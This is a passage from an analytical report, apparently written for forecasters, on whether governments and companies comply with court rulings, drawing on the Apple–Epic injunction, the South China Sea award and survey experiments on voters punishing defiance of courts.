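Vallbé measured compliance by averaging country experts' ratings of how often the government complies with important decisions it disagrees with, one rating for the high court and one for all other courts. Free media and clean elections had large positive associations with compliance. Control of the judicial council by judges had no significant association on its own, and more powerful councils were associated with lower compliance.

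More powerful judicial councils were associated with less compliance where politicians controlled them and more compliance where judges had a majority. A government that controls promotions can make judges cautious or set them against one another, as Poland's did after it changed how members of its council were chosen. A forecaster who gives a country credit just for having a judicial council could therefore move the forecast in the wrong direction.

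Expert ratings of compliance have a serious weakness, because a dictatorship can score well if its judges never rule against it in anything important. This is the selection effect from Vanberg's model, and Vallbé warns against treating high compliance as a sign of judicial independence. The associations may also partly reflect reverse causation, since a government that respects courts is more likely to tolerate a free press. Vallbé found little sign that past compliance predicted later changes to the councils, but this does not rule out reverse causation for the media and elections.

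### International tribunals

In most records, states that lose before international judges comply late or partially more often than they openly defy the ruling, even though the judges have no police force to compel them.

The European Court of Human Rights rules on complaints against members of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. A committee of the members' governments keeps each case open until it is satisfied that the losing state has compensated the victim and dealt with the cause. Researchers usually study "leading" judgments, which reveal a new problem and often require a change of law or practice. The 2022 edition of *Justice Delayed and Justice Denied*, an annual report by Democracy Reporting International and the European Implementation Network, found that about 37.5% of leading judgments against EU states from the previous ten years were still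 open. That figure is an upper limit on the share states were refusing to implement, because some of the open judgments were recent and others had been partly implemented.

The 2025 edition covers 650 judgments of that court and 382 of the EU's Court of Justice. re:constitution (2026) summarises its findings as delay, partial compliance and occasional outright defiance. Ireland was the only EU state with an "excellent" rating for its record at the Court of Justice, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Ireland ‘compliant’ on CJEU ruling implementation* (2025).

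The Court of Justice can also impose fines. In June 2024 it ordered Hungary to pay €200 million, plus €1 million a day, for failing to implement a 2020 ruling on asylum. Orbán's government refused to pay, so the European Commission deducted the money from Hungary's EU funds. Implementing the asylum ruling still required the government's cooperation.

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights often orders several measures in one judgment, such as compensation, a public apology, a new law and the prosecution of those responsible. *The Effectiveness of the Inter-American System of Human Rights Protection* (Fernando Basch and colleagues, 2010) examined remedies that the court and the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights had ordered, recommended or approved between 2001 and 2006. States had fully carried out 36% of them, partly carried out 14% and done nothing about 50%. They were much more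 likely to pay money than to punish perpetrators.

Reported compliance rates depend heavily on whether researchers count measures or whole judgments. Suppose every judgment orders five measures, and a state has an independent 60% chance of carrying out each. It will carry out all five in about 8% of judgments (0.6⁵) and none in about 1% (0.4⁵). Researchers could accurately report that the state carries out 60% of measures, complies fully with 8% of judgments, or complies at least partly with 99% of them.

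The International Court of Justice hears disputes between states. In *Adjudicating in Anarchy* (2004), Tom Ginsburg and Richard McAdams put compliance with its judgments at about two thirds. In a book published the same year, Constanze Schulte assessed compliance with final judgments more favourably, partly because states that resist at first often comply eventually. Libya, for example, withdrew its forces from the Aouzou Strip in 1994, within four months of the ruling that awarded the territory to Chad. The United States rejected a 1986 judgment in favour of Nicaragua and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance. Nicaragua dropped its claim for compensation in 1991, after a government friendlier to Washington took office.

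Compliance also varies with how a case reaches the court. Eric Posner and John Yoo reported in *Judicial Independence in International Tribunals* (2005) that compliance was higher when both states had agreed to submit the particular dispute than when one had sued under an older, general acceptance of the court's authority. States that agree to submit a dispute are probably those that could accept losing it. The same selection effect keeps rulers who would not accept defeat out of the record of election losers.

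World Trade Organization (WTO) rulings have one of the best compliance records. Bruce Wilson's *Compliance by WTO Members with Adverse WTO Dispute Settlement Rulings* (2007) found that nearly every losing government had said it would comply and that most had already done so. The loser gets a "reasonable period of time" to change its policy. If it has not complied by then, the winner can seek permission to retaliate with tariffs. However, the loser usually owes nothing for harm done before that period ends, so a government can break a rule for several years, comply on time and still benefit overall.

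After losing a WTO case to Brazil over cotton subsidies, the United States agreed in 2010 to pay about $147 million a year to a fund for Brazilian cotton growers while it kept most of the subsidies. Brazil accepted the arrangement, so it is hard to say whether this was evasion or a settlement. Since December 2019, governments that lose have had an easier way to avoid complying. The WTO's appeals body has too few members to hear cases because the United States has blocked appointments, so a government can indefinitely stop a ruling from taking effect by appealing it. A compliance rate for recent rulings would miss these cases because governments don't have to comply with a ruling that hasn't taken effect.

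Investment tribunals order states to compensate foreign companies, and most states have agreed that their courts will enforce these awards. A winner can therefore try to seize a state's commercial property abroad. Argentina refused for years to pay several awards, arguing that the companies had to apply to its own courts first. In 2012 the United States withdrew trade preferences from Argentina over unpaid awards, and in 2013 Argentina settled five of them at a discount, mainly with bonds. Many winners settle privately for less than the award, so nobody can calculate a reliable rate of full payment.

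### China and the South China Sea award

The South China Sea award of 2016 is the best-known recent refusal by a great power. The Philippines brought the case in January 2013 under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, after China had taken control of Scarborough Shoal, a fishing ground west of Luzon. China refused to take part. It argued that the dispute was really about sovereignty, which the convention does not cover, and about sea boundaries, which China had excluded from compulsory arbitration in 2006. The five arbitrators decided that they could hear most of the claims, and on 12 July 2016 they ruled overwhelmingly for the Philippines:

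- China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources throughout the "nine-dash line", which encloses most of the sea.
- No feature in the Spratly Islands was entitled to an exclusive economic zone, the area of up to 200 nautical miles in which a state controls fishing and drilling.
- China had violated Philippine rights by interfering with fishing and oil exploration and by building an artificial island on Mischief Reef.
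- It had unlawfully kept Filipino fishers away from Scarborough Shoal and had severely damaged coral reefs.

China called the 2016 South China Sea arbitration award "null and void". This open defiance was easy to forecast, because China had announced before the ruling that it would not accept the result and had already built artificial islands there. Complying would have meant abandoning Mischief Reef and giving up a claim to waters that the government had taught its citizens to regard as theirs. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea makes such awards binding but creates no body to enforce them, and China has a veto in the Security Council.

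The Philippines, which had won the case, did not press China to comply either. Rodrigo Duterte had become president twelve days before the ruling, and he shelved it while he sought Chinese investment. After he visited Beijing that October, Filipino fishers were able to return to the waters around Scarborough Shoal. In 2019 the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative, a project at CSIS, judged that China's conduct matched two of the award's 11 parts, even though China rejected the whole award. But the change at the shoal looks more like the result of a bargain with Duterte than obedience to the arbitrators.

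That improvement did not last. Duterte's successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., again based Philippine policy on the award, and Chinese coast guard ships have repeatedly used water cannon against Philippine vessels. In September 2025 China announced a nature reserve at Scarborough Shoal. A forecasting question about compliance with such a ruling needs a date as well as a list of actions, because the answer for the shoal would have differed between 2017 and 2025.

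Shortly before the award, the political scientist Graham Allison argued that no permanent member of the Security Council had ever accepted an international ruling that it believed infringed its sovereignty or security. His claim is a useful warning but hard to test, because whenever a great power complies, one can say that the ruling did not touch its vital interests. Other cases suggest that power matters less than what the ruling requires. Russia seized the Greenpeace ship Arctic Sunrise in 2013 and boycotted the case that the Netherlands brought over it. It ignored an order to release the ship and crew on bail, then freed the crew under an amnesty, returned the ship and in 2019 paid €2.7 million, about half of what the arbitrators awarded. India, which is much stronger than Bangladesh, took part in a case about their sea boundary and accepted a 2014 ruling that gave Bangladesh most of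 the disputed area.

### Which rulings governments follow

The burden a remedy places on a government is the best single guide to whether it will comply. American officials usually released a detainee after a second order, but they fought much harder against orders that blocked a whole policy. Latin American governments paid compensation more readily than they prosecuted their own soldiers and police. A forecaster can assess this burden before the ruling, because plaintiffs have to tell the court what they are asking for.

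Compliance also depends on how many people have to act. Alexandra Huneeus (2011), in *Courts Resisting Courts*, found that governments carried out fewer than half of the Inter-American Court's orders that needed only the executive, and a much smaller share of those that also needed prosecutors or judges. Even a president who wants to comply cannot order an independent court to reopen a trial. "Delayed but not Derailed" (Stiansen 2019), a study of European judgments that required new laws, suggests that the need for legislation delays compliance more than it prevents it. When a ruling requires legislation, a forecaster should therefore lower the chance of compliance within one year by much more than the chance within ten.

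Clear orders make evasion easier to detect. The Supreme Court endorsed an order that the Trump administration "facilitate" the return of Kilmar Abrego Garcia, whom it had deported to El Salvador by mistake. Officials then argued about how much that word required, and he came back about two months later. An order to release a named person by 5 p.m. leaves much less to argue about. But the effect of clarity is hard to measure, because the problems that lead judges to write vague orders are difficult ones that would lower compliance anyway.

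Domestic allies are people inside the losing country who gain if it complies. In November 2003 the WTO's appeals body ruled against American steel tariffs, and the EU threatened retaliation against exports from politically important states, including Florida's citrus fruit. American manufacturers that bought steel already wanted the tariffs gone. President George W. Bush lifted them within a month. In the detention cases, the allies were lawyers who noticed missed deadlines and went back to court. China had no comparable group that could publicly press it to accept the South China Sea award.

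Evidence from Costa Rica and from Vallbé's comparison gives good support to the idea that governments are more likely to comply when violations are visible, but only if someone who sees the violation objects. China has kept its installations on Mischief Reef, although anyone with satellite pictures can see them.

The level of the court is a weaker guide to compliance than one might expect. The Trump administration told lower courts that one district judge's ruling on bond hearings did not bind it, an argument that would be much harder to make about a Supreme Court decision. But the Supreme Court has often ruled for the administration, so there are few cases that show how the administration responds to a major loss there. In Vallbé's data, experts rate compliance with high courts and with ordinary courts very similarly, but the same experts give both ratings and may be scoring a government's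 general attitude to judges. Even so, if a government ignores its lower courts, a forecaster should not assume that it will obey the highest one.

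## Compliance records: companies facing adverse rulings and orders

Companies should be easier to forecast than governments because they usually face an enforcer much stronger than themselves, but the data on them are worse. Regulators announce the orders and settlements they win but rarely publish how often companies comply with them. Most available statistics measure a proxy for compliance, such as whether a company that settled one criminal case later faced another.

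### Repeat offending, arbitration awards and inspections

American prosecutors often settle with a company through a deferred prosecution agreement, in which they file a charge but suspend it while the company pays a penalty and reforms. In a non-prosecution agreement, they file no charge. Public Citizen's *Soft on Corporate Crime* (2019) identified 38 companies that faced new federal criminal enforcement after one of these agreements, and 24 of them then received at least one more agreement. Law firms that track the agreements had counted roughly 500 by then, which suggests a rate of about 8%. The rate is rough because some companies had signed several agreements and others had signed too recently to have had much time to reoffend.

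In 2021 Lisa Monaco, then deputy attorney general, said that 10% to 20% of significant corporate criminal settlements involved a company that had settled before. This is a share of settlements rather than of companies, so a few companies that settle repeatedly can raise the figure well above the chance that a typical company reoffends.

Reoffending is also different from breaking the agreement. A bank that helps clients evade tax and later rigs exchange rates is a repeat offender, even if it complied with the tax settlement. Conversely, the Justice Department said in May 2024 that Boeing had breached its 2021 agreement over the 737 MAX by failing to run an adequate anti-fraud programme, but it did not charge the company with a new crime. A judge dismissed the original charge in November 2025, at the department's request, after the two sides reached another settlement.

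Researchers disagree about whether lenient settlements work. *Crime and Punishment*, a study of American prosecutions, found that companies given deferred prosecution later committed less crime and accounting misconduct than companies that pleaded guilty, but more regulatory violations. Prosecutors choose which companies get which deal, so the deals may not have caused either difference. *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, an article in the Texas Law Review, found that reoffending by public companies was rising. Repeat offenders were much larger than other offenders but paid smaller fines relative to their revenue and market value. Large companies have more employees who might break the law, which could partly explain why they reoffend more, but not why their fines are relatively smaller.

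There seems to be no comparable count for consent decrees, which are orders a company accepts rather than fights. In 2011 and 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, obtained privacy or security orders against Google, Twitter, Facebook and Myspace. Three of the four later paid penalties over alleged breaches. Google paid $22.5 million, Twitter $150 million and Facebook $5 billion. The rate of penalties is probably much lower for ordinary companies, because these orders last 20 years and the FTC watches companies like these closely.

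Commercial arbitration, in which companies pay a private tribunal to settle a dispute, has a better compliance record. In a 2008 survey of in-house lawyers by Queen Mary University of London and PwC, 84% said that losers voluntarily complied in more than 76% of their cases. The survey relied on the lawyers' own accounts rather than a sample of awards. "Voluntarily" also overstates the losers' freedom to refuse, because courts in most countries will enforce an unpaid award against the loser's property.

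Studies of inspections and penalties use better methods, though they concern routine rules rather than orders against a named company. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 California workplaces that regulators had chosen at random for a safety inspection with 409 similar ones. Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces. Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that in the year after one additional fine against an American pulp or paper mill, water pollution violations across the state fell by about two thirds, mostly because the fine deterred other mills.

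More inspections do not always raise compliance much. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues described an experiment that doubled the inspection rate for some factories in the Indian state of Gujarat but raised compliance only slightly. They suggest that the extra inspections, which were random, missed the extreme polluters that inspectors would have picked themselves. In the deterrence model, an inspection raises the expected penalty only if it is likely to lead to a penalty.

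### Apple and the App Store injunction

Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued Apple in 2020 over the rules of its App Store. Apple won most of the case, but in September 2021 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ordered it to stop banning developers from including buttons, links or other "calls to action" that direct customers to other ways of paying. Apple usually took 30% of purchases made inside an app, so it could lose money whenever a customer followed such a link. An appeals court put the injunction on hold, and it did not take effect until 17 January 2024.

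Apple then allowed links, but charged developers 27% of whatever a customer bought within seven days of following one. Developers also had to pay for card processing, which generally cost them more than the three percentage points they saved. If processing cost 5%, a developer would pay $3.20 on a $10 purchase through a link and $3.00 on the same purchase inside the app. Apple also kept links off the pages where people were making purchases, and showed a warning screen that its staff had discussed making "scarier". By May 2024, 34 of about 136,000 developers had applied to use links.

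The court decisions reprinted in Apple's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) give an unusually full account of how a company chose its response. In May 2023 Apple's staff compared two plans:

- Charge no commission but restrict where links could appear and what they could look like. Apple expected to lose between hundreds of millions and billions of dollars in revenue.
- Charge 27% and lift most of the restrictions. Apple expected to lose tens of millions.

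Apple eventually adopted the commission from one plan and the restrictions from the other. Phil Schiller, a senior executive who had sat through the trial, doubted that the injunction allowed a commission, while Luca Maestri, the finance chief, wanted one of 27%. Tim Cook, the chief executive, broke the tie in July 2023.

In March 2024, Epic asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to enforce the injunction. At the first hearings, an Apple finance vice president testified that the company had chosen the 27% rate on 16 January 2024, but it had done so six months earlier. Apple also claimed legal privilege over more than a third of the relevant documents, then withdrew about 42% of those claims after a magistrate judge rejected most of a sample. Gonzalez Rogers concluded that Apple profited from the delay.

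On 30 April 2025, more than 15 months after the injunction took effect, she held Apple in contempt for wilfully violating it. She barred any commission on purchases outside apps, listed the restrictions Apple had to drop, and referred the company and the vice president to prosecutors. Apple changed its American rules within days. The new order was much more specific than the old one and carried a threat of prosecution, and it is hard to say which mattered more.

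The appeals have partly helped Apple. In December 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the contempt finding but ruled that a permanent ban on commissions was too punitive. It told Gonzalez Rogers to work out what Apple could charge. Tsai (2026), in *Apple Granted Stay Over External Purchase Fee*, cites press reports that Apple was still charging nothing in April 2026.

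In June the Supreme Court agreed to review the contempt finding. Apple asked to pause work on setting a commission in the meantime, but Gonzalez Rogers refused on 11 August, saying a pause would only serve Apple's "propensity for delay" (MLex's *Apple loses bid to stay app store litigation during Supreme Court review*, 2026). Apple had agreed to submit its proposed fee within 24 hours of a refusal, according to Epic Games' *Opposition to Administrative Stay* (2026). The Supreme Court gave it a further pause of about a day, after which Apple proposed 15% (Law360's *Supreme Court's Apple App Store Pause Lifted After 24 Hours*).

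Apple and Epic are now disputing how Apple arrived at its proposed rates. In a November filing quoted by Tsai, Epic said that agreed search terms had matched 122,884 documents and that Apple was withholding more than 99% of them as irrelevant. The court has given Apple until 8 December to hand over a sample of 3,200 documents, according to *Judge Orders Apple to Produce 3,200-Document Sample for Epic Games* (Levytam, 2026).

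### The case for calling it lawful advocacy

Apple argues that it did what the injunction required. The order did not mention commissions, as the Ninth Circuit acknowledged. Apple also argues that courts should punish a company only for breaking an order's clear terms, since otherwise nobody can know in advance what is forbidden. On this view, a company may read an order narrowly, just as a taxpayer may claim every deduction, and the winner can always ask the judge for a clearer order.

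Some American courts take this approach. After a judge blocked a federal moratorium on offshore drilling in 2010, the Interior Department imposed another with the same scope, and a different appeals court held that this was not contempt. The Ninth Circuit rejected strict literalism because it would let a company invent a new scheme after each order. It also read "prohibiting" to include making something so expensive that no sensible developer would do it.

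The Supreme Court's *Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026) limits the review to whether a company can be in contempt for violating only the "spirit" of an injunction. The federal government took no side between the companies but rejected the "spirit" standard (AppleInsider's *Amicus briefs show strong support of Apple's Epic arguments* (2026)). The government has its own interest in a narrow standard, because judges have often found it in violation of their orders. Levytam (2026), in *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal*, reports that Spotify and Microsoft also back Epic. Epic warns of "a never-ending game of whack-a-mole" if Apple wins (Law360's *'No Fair Ground Of Doubt'*).

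The argument that Apple was engaged in lawful advocacy is strong for its appeals, which won a stay, a partial reversal and Supreme Court review. It is much weaker for the rest of Apple's conduct. The Ninth Circuit found that two of the restrictions, on buttons and on the wording of links, broke the letter of the injunction, and lawful advocacy does not include false testimony. Even if Apple wins, its 27% commission made the links nearly useless to developers. Charging it would still count as evasion under the definition used here, though a forecasting question about whether Apple "was in contempt" might resolve to "no".

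### Facebook's privacy order

Facebook's 2012 settlement with the FTC barred the company from misrepresenting how much control users had over their data. It also required Facebook to get users' consent before sharing data beyond their privacy settings, to run a privacy programme, and to have an outside assessment every two years.

The FTC later alleged that Facebook had broken this order almost from the start. Apps could collect data about a user's friends even if those friends had never installed the app. Facebook announced in April 2014 that it would end this, but let existing apps continue for another year and gave some companies access until 2018. The outside assessments did not stop the data collection. PwC, which Facebook paid to carry them out, reported that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively between 2015 and 2017, a period that included much of the Cambridge Analytica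 affair.

In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. The FTC opened an investigation, and in July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion without admitting the allegations. A federal judge approved the settlement in April 2020. The penalty came seven years after the first order, and the press did more than official monitoring to bring it about.

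The penalty was about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue. Investors already expected a fine of several billion dollars, so the slight rise in Facebook's share price when the amount leaked shows only that the news was no worse than they had feared. Some critics nonetheless took the rise as proof that the fine was trivial. Two of the five FTC commissioners voted against the settlement, partly because it did not hold executives to account.

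The new order required Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, to certify compliance personally, with possible criminal penalties for a false statement. It is unclear how much this changed the company's behaviour. In May 2023 the FTC alleged that the company, by then called Meta, had violated the 2020 order as well, and proposed to ban it from profiting from data on users under 18. Meta denied the allegations and went to court to challenge the FTC's power to change the order.

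### X in Brazil

Alexandre de Moraes, a judge on Brazil's Supreme Court, ordered X to block accounts that he accused of spreading disinformation and attacking democratic institutions. In April 2024 Elon Musk, who controls X, said that the company would lift the restrictions on such accounts. Days later, X's Brazilian lawyers told the court that it would keep obeying the orders. A forecaster who relied on Musk's announcement would have been wrong about what X did that month but right about the summer, when it refused new orders.

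| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 August | X closes its Brazilian office, saying that Moraes had threatened its legal representative with arrest |
| 28 August | Moraes gives X 24 hours to name a new representative, as Brazilian law requires |
| 30 August | X has not named one, and Moraes orders internet providers to block it |
| 2 September | A panel of five Supreme Court judges unanimously upholds the block |
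| 13 September | Moraes has about $3 million taken from the accounts of X and Starlink to pay fines |
| 20 September | X names a representative and begins to comply |
| 8 October | Moraes lifts the block after X has paid about $5 million in total |

X refused to comply for three weeks after the block, then did what Moraes had demanded. It had more than 20 million users in Brazil, and some of them were moving to rivals such as Bluesky. Moraes had also frozen the accounts of Starlink, a satellite internet provider belonging to another of Musk's companies, which had far more to lose in Brazil than X did. The fines alone were too small to explain the change. The block probably mattered most, but it and the pressure on Starlink came within two days of each other, so their effects are hard to separate.

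### Do companies evade rather than defy?

Lawyers often say that companies seldom defy a court openly but frequently evade its orders. Apple and Facebook fit this description, since both said throughout that they were complying. X and Uber are exceptions. Uber announced in September 2014 that it would keep operating in Germany despite a nationwide court ban. Both were foreign companies that refused an order in a country where they had relatively little to seize.

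The first half of the claim is probably right for companies with large operations in the country concerned. Open defiance makes news, so if it were common among them, we would know of many more examples. The second half is harder to test. Evasion is discovered mainly when someone investigates, and nobody counts the companies that quietly obey, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often companies evade.

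### Indicators specific to companies

| Indicator | Apple | Facebook | X in Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue at stake | Up to billions of dollars, but a small share of sales | The data behind nearly all its revenue | A small part of its business |
| Local assets and staff | Headquarters in the country | Headquarters in the country | Few, apart from Starlink's |
| Ability to leave the market | None in practice | None in practice | High |
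| Personal liability of executives | Little until 2025 | Little until 2020 | Threat to its local representative |
| Earlier conduct | A 27% fee in the Netherlands | An FTC complaint in 2011 | Threat to defy orders in April |
| Response | Evasion | Alleged evasion | Open defiance, then compliance |

Local assets and the ability to leave seem to influence how a company resists. Apple and Facebook could not leave the United States, so they had to at least appear to comply. X could close its office in Brazil and keep serving Brazilians from abroad until Justice Alexandre de Moraes ordered internet providers to block it. A forecaster should therefore check whether a state can block the product or act against an affiliated company, as well as what the company itself owns there.

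Comparing the gain from resisting with the likely penalty is more useful than looking at the share of revenue at stake. Apple fought hard to avoid losing $1 billion, though that would have been only about 0.3% of its annual sales. It expected to keep hundreds of millions of dollars or more by resisting, and the contempt order mostly took away future commissions rather than past ones.

Personal liability probably matters too. Shareholders alleged in a Delaware lawsuit that Facebook had overpaid the FTC to protect Zuckerberg from being named personally. The defendants settled in July 2025, on the second day of the trial, so no court ruled on the allegation. Threats against named officials worked well in the American detention cases. But X responded to an alleged threat of arrest by removing the person who could be arrested, so the threat has to be against someone the company cannot withdraw.

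Apple's earlier conduct gave the best warning of what it would do in the United States. After the Dutch competition regulator ordered it to let dating apps use other payment systems, Apple also charged those apps a 27% commission. By October 2022, only one developer had signed up for alternative payments in the Netherlands and South Korea combined. Anyone who knew this could have predicted the American commission almost exactly, more than a year before Apple announced it.

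Internal documents can be more informative than any of these indicators, but outsiders usually see them too late to help a forecast. Apple's became public through hearings that began four months after the injunction took effect, and the most damaging ones emerged only in 2025. Published terms can be a good substitute. On the day Apple announced its 27% commission, a developer who knew what card processing cost could work out that almost nobody would use the links.

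## Experiments: whether the public punishes refusal

Unlike a company, a president who ignores a court or an election result often has nobody above her to penalise her. In Fearon's and Vanberg's models, the public penalises her by protesting or voting against her. Experiments can test part of this by telling randomly chosen people that a politician has broken a rule and measuring whether their support falls. Support usually falls, but often by too little to worry a politician with a comfortable lead, and her own party's voters tend to be the most forgiving.

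### Trading democratic conduct against party and policy

*Democracy in America?* (Graham and Svolik, 2020) asked 1,691 Americans in 2018 to choose between pairs of imaginary candidates for a state legislature. The candidates' party, policies, age, profession and other traits varied at random. In some pairs, one candidate had taken an undemocratic position, such as saying that a governor from his party should ignore unfavourable rulings by judges the other party had appointed.

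An undemocratic position reduced a candidate's share of the vote by 11.7 percentage points, from 50.0% to 38.3%. Wanting to ignore court rulings reduced it by 14.1 points, more than any other undemocratic position except wanting to prosecute journalists (16.1 points). Respondents punished candidates even more for extramarital affairs or underpaying taxes. The vast majority had rated the same undemocratic positions as undemocratic in a survey one to three weeks earlier, so a failure to recognise the violations does not explain the weaker punishment.

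The 11.7-point loss is probably larger than a candidate would suffer in a real election, because random assignment produces many unusual candidates, such as very liberal Republicans. In pairs that resembled real contests, the loss was only 3.5 points. With that loss, a candidate who would have won by 54% to 46% would still win by 50.5% to 49.5%.

Respondents were also much more forgiving of their own party:

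| Party of the undemocratic candidate | Support if both candidates are neutral | Support after the violation | Share of supporters lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent's own party | 63.1% | 54.8% | 13% |
| The other party | 37.0% | 24.4% | 34% |

Many respondents crossed party lines in this experiment, so candidates had many crossover votes to lose. Few voters cross over in real American elections, so most of any loss would have to come from the candidate's own party, where only about one supporter in eight defected.

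Graham and Svolik explain the pattern with a model in which a voter dislikes candidates whose policies are far from her own and also dislikes undemocratic conduct. Some voters near the centre will choose the more democratic candidate whichever side he is on. With one policy issue, they are the voters whose distance from the midpoint between the candidates is less than

cost of the violation ÷ (2 × weight of the issue × gap between the candidates).

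Suppose the violation lowers a candidate's score with voters by 2, the policy issue has a weight of 8, and the candidates stand at −0.2 and 0.2 on a policy scale. Voters within about 0.31 of the midpoint will reject the undemocratic candidate even if they prefer that candidate's policy. If the candidates move apart to −0.4 and 0.4, that distance halves to about 0.16, even though voters care as much about democracy as before. The experiment fits this reasonably well. Undemocratic candidates lost about 13 points among voters who saw little policy difference between the candidates, but only about 3 points, which was not distinguishable from zero, among those who saw the largest differences.

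A real election in Montana gave a similar result, though the offence was an assault rather than a refusal to honour a formal outcome. The day before a special election for Congress in 2017, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter. Many people had already voted by post, so Graham and Svolik could compare how the Republican vote had changed since 2016 among postal voters and among election-day voters. Voters punished him by crossing party lines only in politically moderate precincts, and he won by six points.

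Other choice experiments had roughly similar results. Graham and Svolik report that Carey and colleagues (2018) also found that American voters punished undemocratic candidates, but that party loyalty could offset the punishment. In nine European countries, people choosing between hypothetical judicial reforms consistently favoured an independent judiciary, although polarisation and declining trust in courts strained that commitment.

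### Ignoring or weakening a court

Experiments about courts find similar limits. *The Costs of Court Curbing*, by Driscoll and Nelson, tested how Americans react to politicians who propose to weaken a court's powers or independence. It found some evidence that people punish these politicians, mostly people who hold the court in high esteem. The punishment was smaller when the politician belonged to the respondent's party, and once respondents knew the candidates' parties and policies, those mattered more than the proposal. But such a proposal can be lawful, so people may react more strongly to a politician who disobeys a ruling.

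Driscoll, Nelson and Jay Krehbiel directly tested how the public reacts to disobedience during the pandemic, as they explained in an interview with Grossmann (2025), *Can judicial review stop a lawless executive?* They told people in the United States, Germany, Hungary and Poland that the government was going ahead with a pandemic policy, and randomly varied whether they said the constitutional court had endorsed it or struck it down. Americans and Germans were less willing to accept the policy if the court had struck it down, but Hungarians and Poles, whose courts had lost much of their independence, were not. Even where the courts were independent, the effect depended on people valuing the rule of law, and Nelson said it "isn't enormous".

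Their book reports that partisanship did not undermine this result, which seems to conflict with the candidate experiments. The findings may differ because respondents were judging a policy, which they could oppose without helping the other party win an election.

The team ran another American survey in early 2025, this time about Trump ignoring a court. Democrats did not punish him further, because they already opposed what he was doing. Only Republicans had support to withdraw, and Nelson said few of them were upset by such challenges to the rule of law.

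A leader can even gain from threatening to disobey. In *Executives Strike Back*, Montgomery, Rogol and Fleming (2024) gave some American respondents a message arguing that Supreme Court decisions one party disliked violated people's rights or came from a politicised court. The message added that a president and some governors from that party planned to ignore the decisions. Respondents from the same party then became more supportive of executives who criticised or disobeyed the court, and more likely to vote for a candidate who had ignored a decision that harmed their party.

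That message combined a complaint about the court with a signal from party leaders, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Real leaders usually supply both, and experiments that describe a violation in neutral language may therefore overestimate the punishment a popular leader would face after defending her actions. Excuses also help governments accused of breaking international law. In survey experiments about military aggression and human rights abuses, denials and claims of mitigating circumstances made both Americans and diplomats less inclined to punish the accused state. International organisations could rebut the denials but only partly offset the other excuses.

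### How much disobedience people expect

Publicising violations could backfire if people conclude that ignoring judges is normal. *Public Reactions to Noncompliance with Judicial Orders* (2021) tested this in Colombia, where anyone can file a *tutela*, which asks a judge to quickly protect a constitutional right. The researchers tracked a set of cases to estimate how often state agencies disobeyed the judges' orders. They then told respondents this rate in three online survey experiments with national quota samples.

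Respondents found the rate of unfulfilled orders unacceptable, even when they heard about mitigating circumstances. Their reaction also depended on how far the rate was from what they expected. Someone who expected 10% of orders to go unfulfilled and learns that it is 30% has more reason to be angry than someone who expected 50%. The public may therefore punish a government less for the same violation in a country where people are used to violations. Krehbiel's comparison of more than 70 countries, which Montgomery and colleagues summarise, is consistent with this. Voters were more likely to punish governments for disobeying courts in countries with an established norm of respecting judges.

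Expectations can change quickly, and the two parties don't always move in the same direction. In early 2025, as courts began ruling on Trump's executive orders, Republicans became more willing to say that officials should sometimes ignore judges from the other party, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Divergence in support for ignoring out-party court decisions* (2025). A forecast based on a 2024 poll would have overestimated how much Republicans would object to officials ignoring those judges a few months later.

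People also excuse violations that they see as retaliation. Bright Line Watch's *Violence, redistricting, and democratic norms in Trump's America* (2025) surveyed 2,750 Americans. Members of both parties thought it inappropriate to answer one violation of democratic norms with another when their own side had started it, but appropriate when the other side had. A leader can therefore reduce the punishment just by persuading her supporters that the judges or election officials cheated first.

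### What supporters believe after a refusal

A leader's refusal to concede can affect whether her supporters think the election was fair, and people who think it was stolen have little reason to punish her for staying. Florian Justwan and Ryan Williamson tested this on 7 November 2020, four days after the American presidential election. They recruited 991 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, and showed some of them a news story about Trump's claims of fraud. In the R Street Institute's *What's the Harm of Refusing to Concede?*, they report that Republicans' views of elections and government shifted more than Democrats' did. They attribute this to Republicans wanting an explanation for the defeat other than that their candidate was less popular.

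Losing seems to do less damage than politicians' claims that the system is unfair. When Americans voted in a simulated election, hearing that their candidate had lost reduced their confidence in the result, but hearing a party politician call the voting system unfair reduced it more. *Angry losers*, another American experiment, found that making people feel an electoral loss had no detectable effect on their anti-democratic attitudes. A forecaster should therefore pay more attention to what the leader is likely to tell her supporters than to how upset they will be.

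Supporters do not always believe the leader, though. Researchers interviewed the same Zambians before and after the 2021 election, which the governing party lost despite its strong control over the election authority. The outgoing president tried to portray the vote as fraudulent, but his party's supporters trusted elections more afterwards than before. Perhaps they found it hard to believe that the opposition had rigged an election run by their own side. This was not a randomised experiment, so other events could also explain the increase.

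If supporters do believe the leader, a poll taken before the election will overstate how much support she would lose by refusing to accept defeat. Suppose 30% of her voters say they would abandon her if she rejected a fair result. If her accusations persuade half of these people that the result was unfair, she can expect to lose only 15% of her voters.

### Games in which people must resist together

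Surveys record each person's opinion separately, but removing a leader usually takes many people acting at once. Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui have studied this kind of joint action in the laboratory with a game based on Weingast's model. A leader can take money from two subordinates, or take it from one and share some with the other, and they can stop her only if both pay to challenge her.

When the players met only once and could not communicate, leaders left both subordinates alone 7% of the time. The figure rose to between 25% and 37% when the subordinates could send each other non-binding messages about what they intended to do. Weingast's solution relies on repeated dealings, but Cason and Mui (2014), in *Coordinating Resistance Through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, found that repetition alone was far from enough to deter leaders and that communication between subordinates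 was critical.

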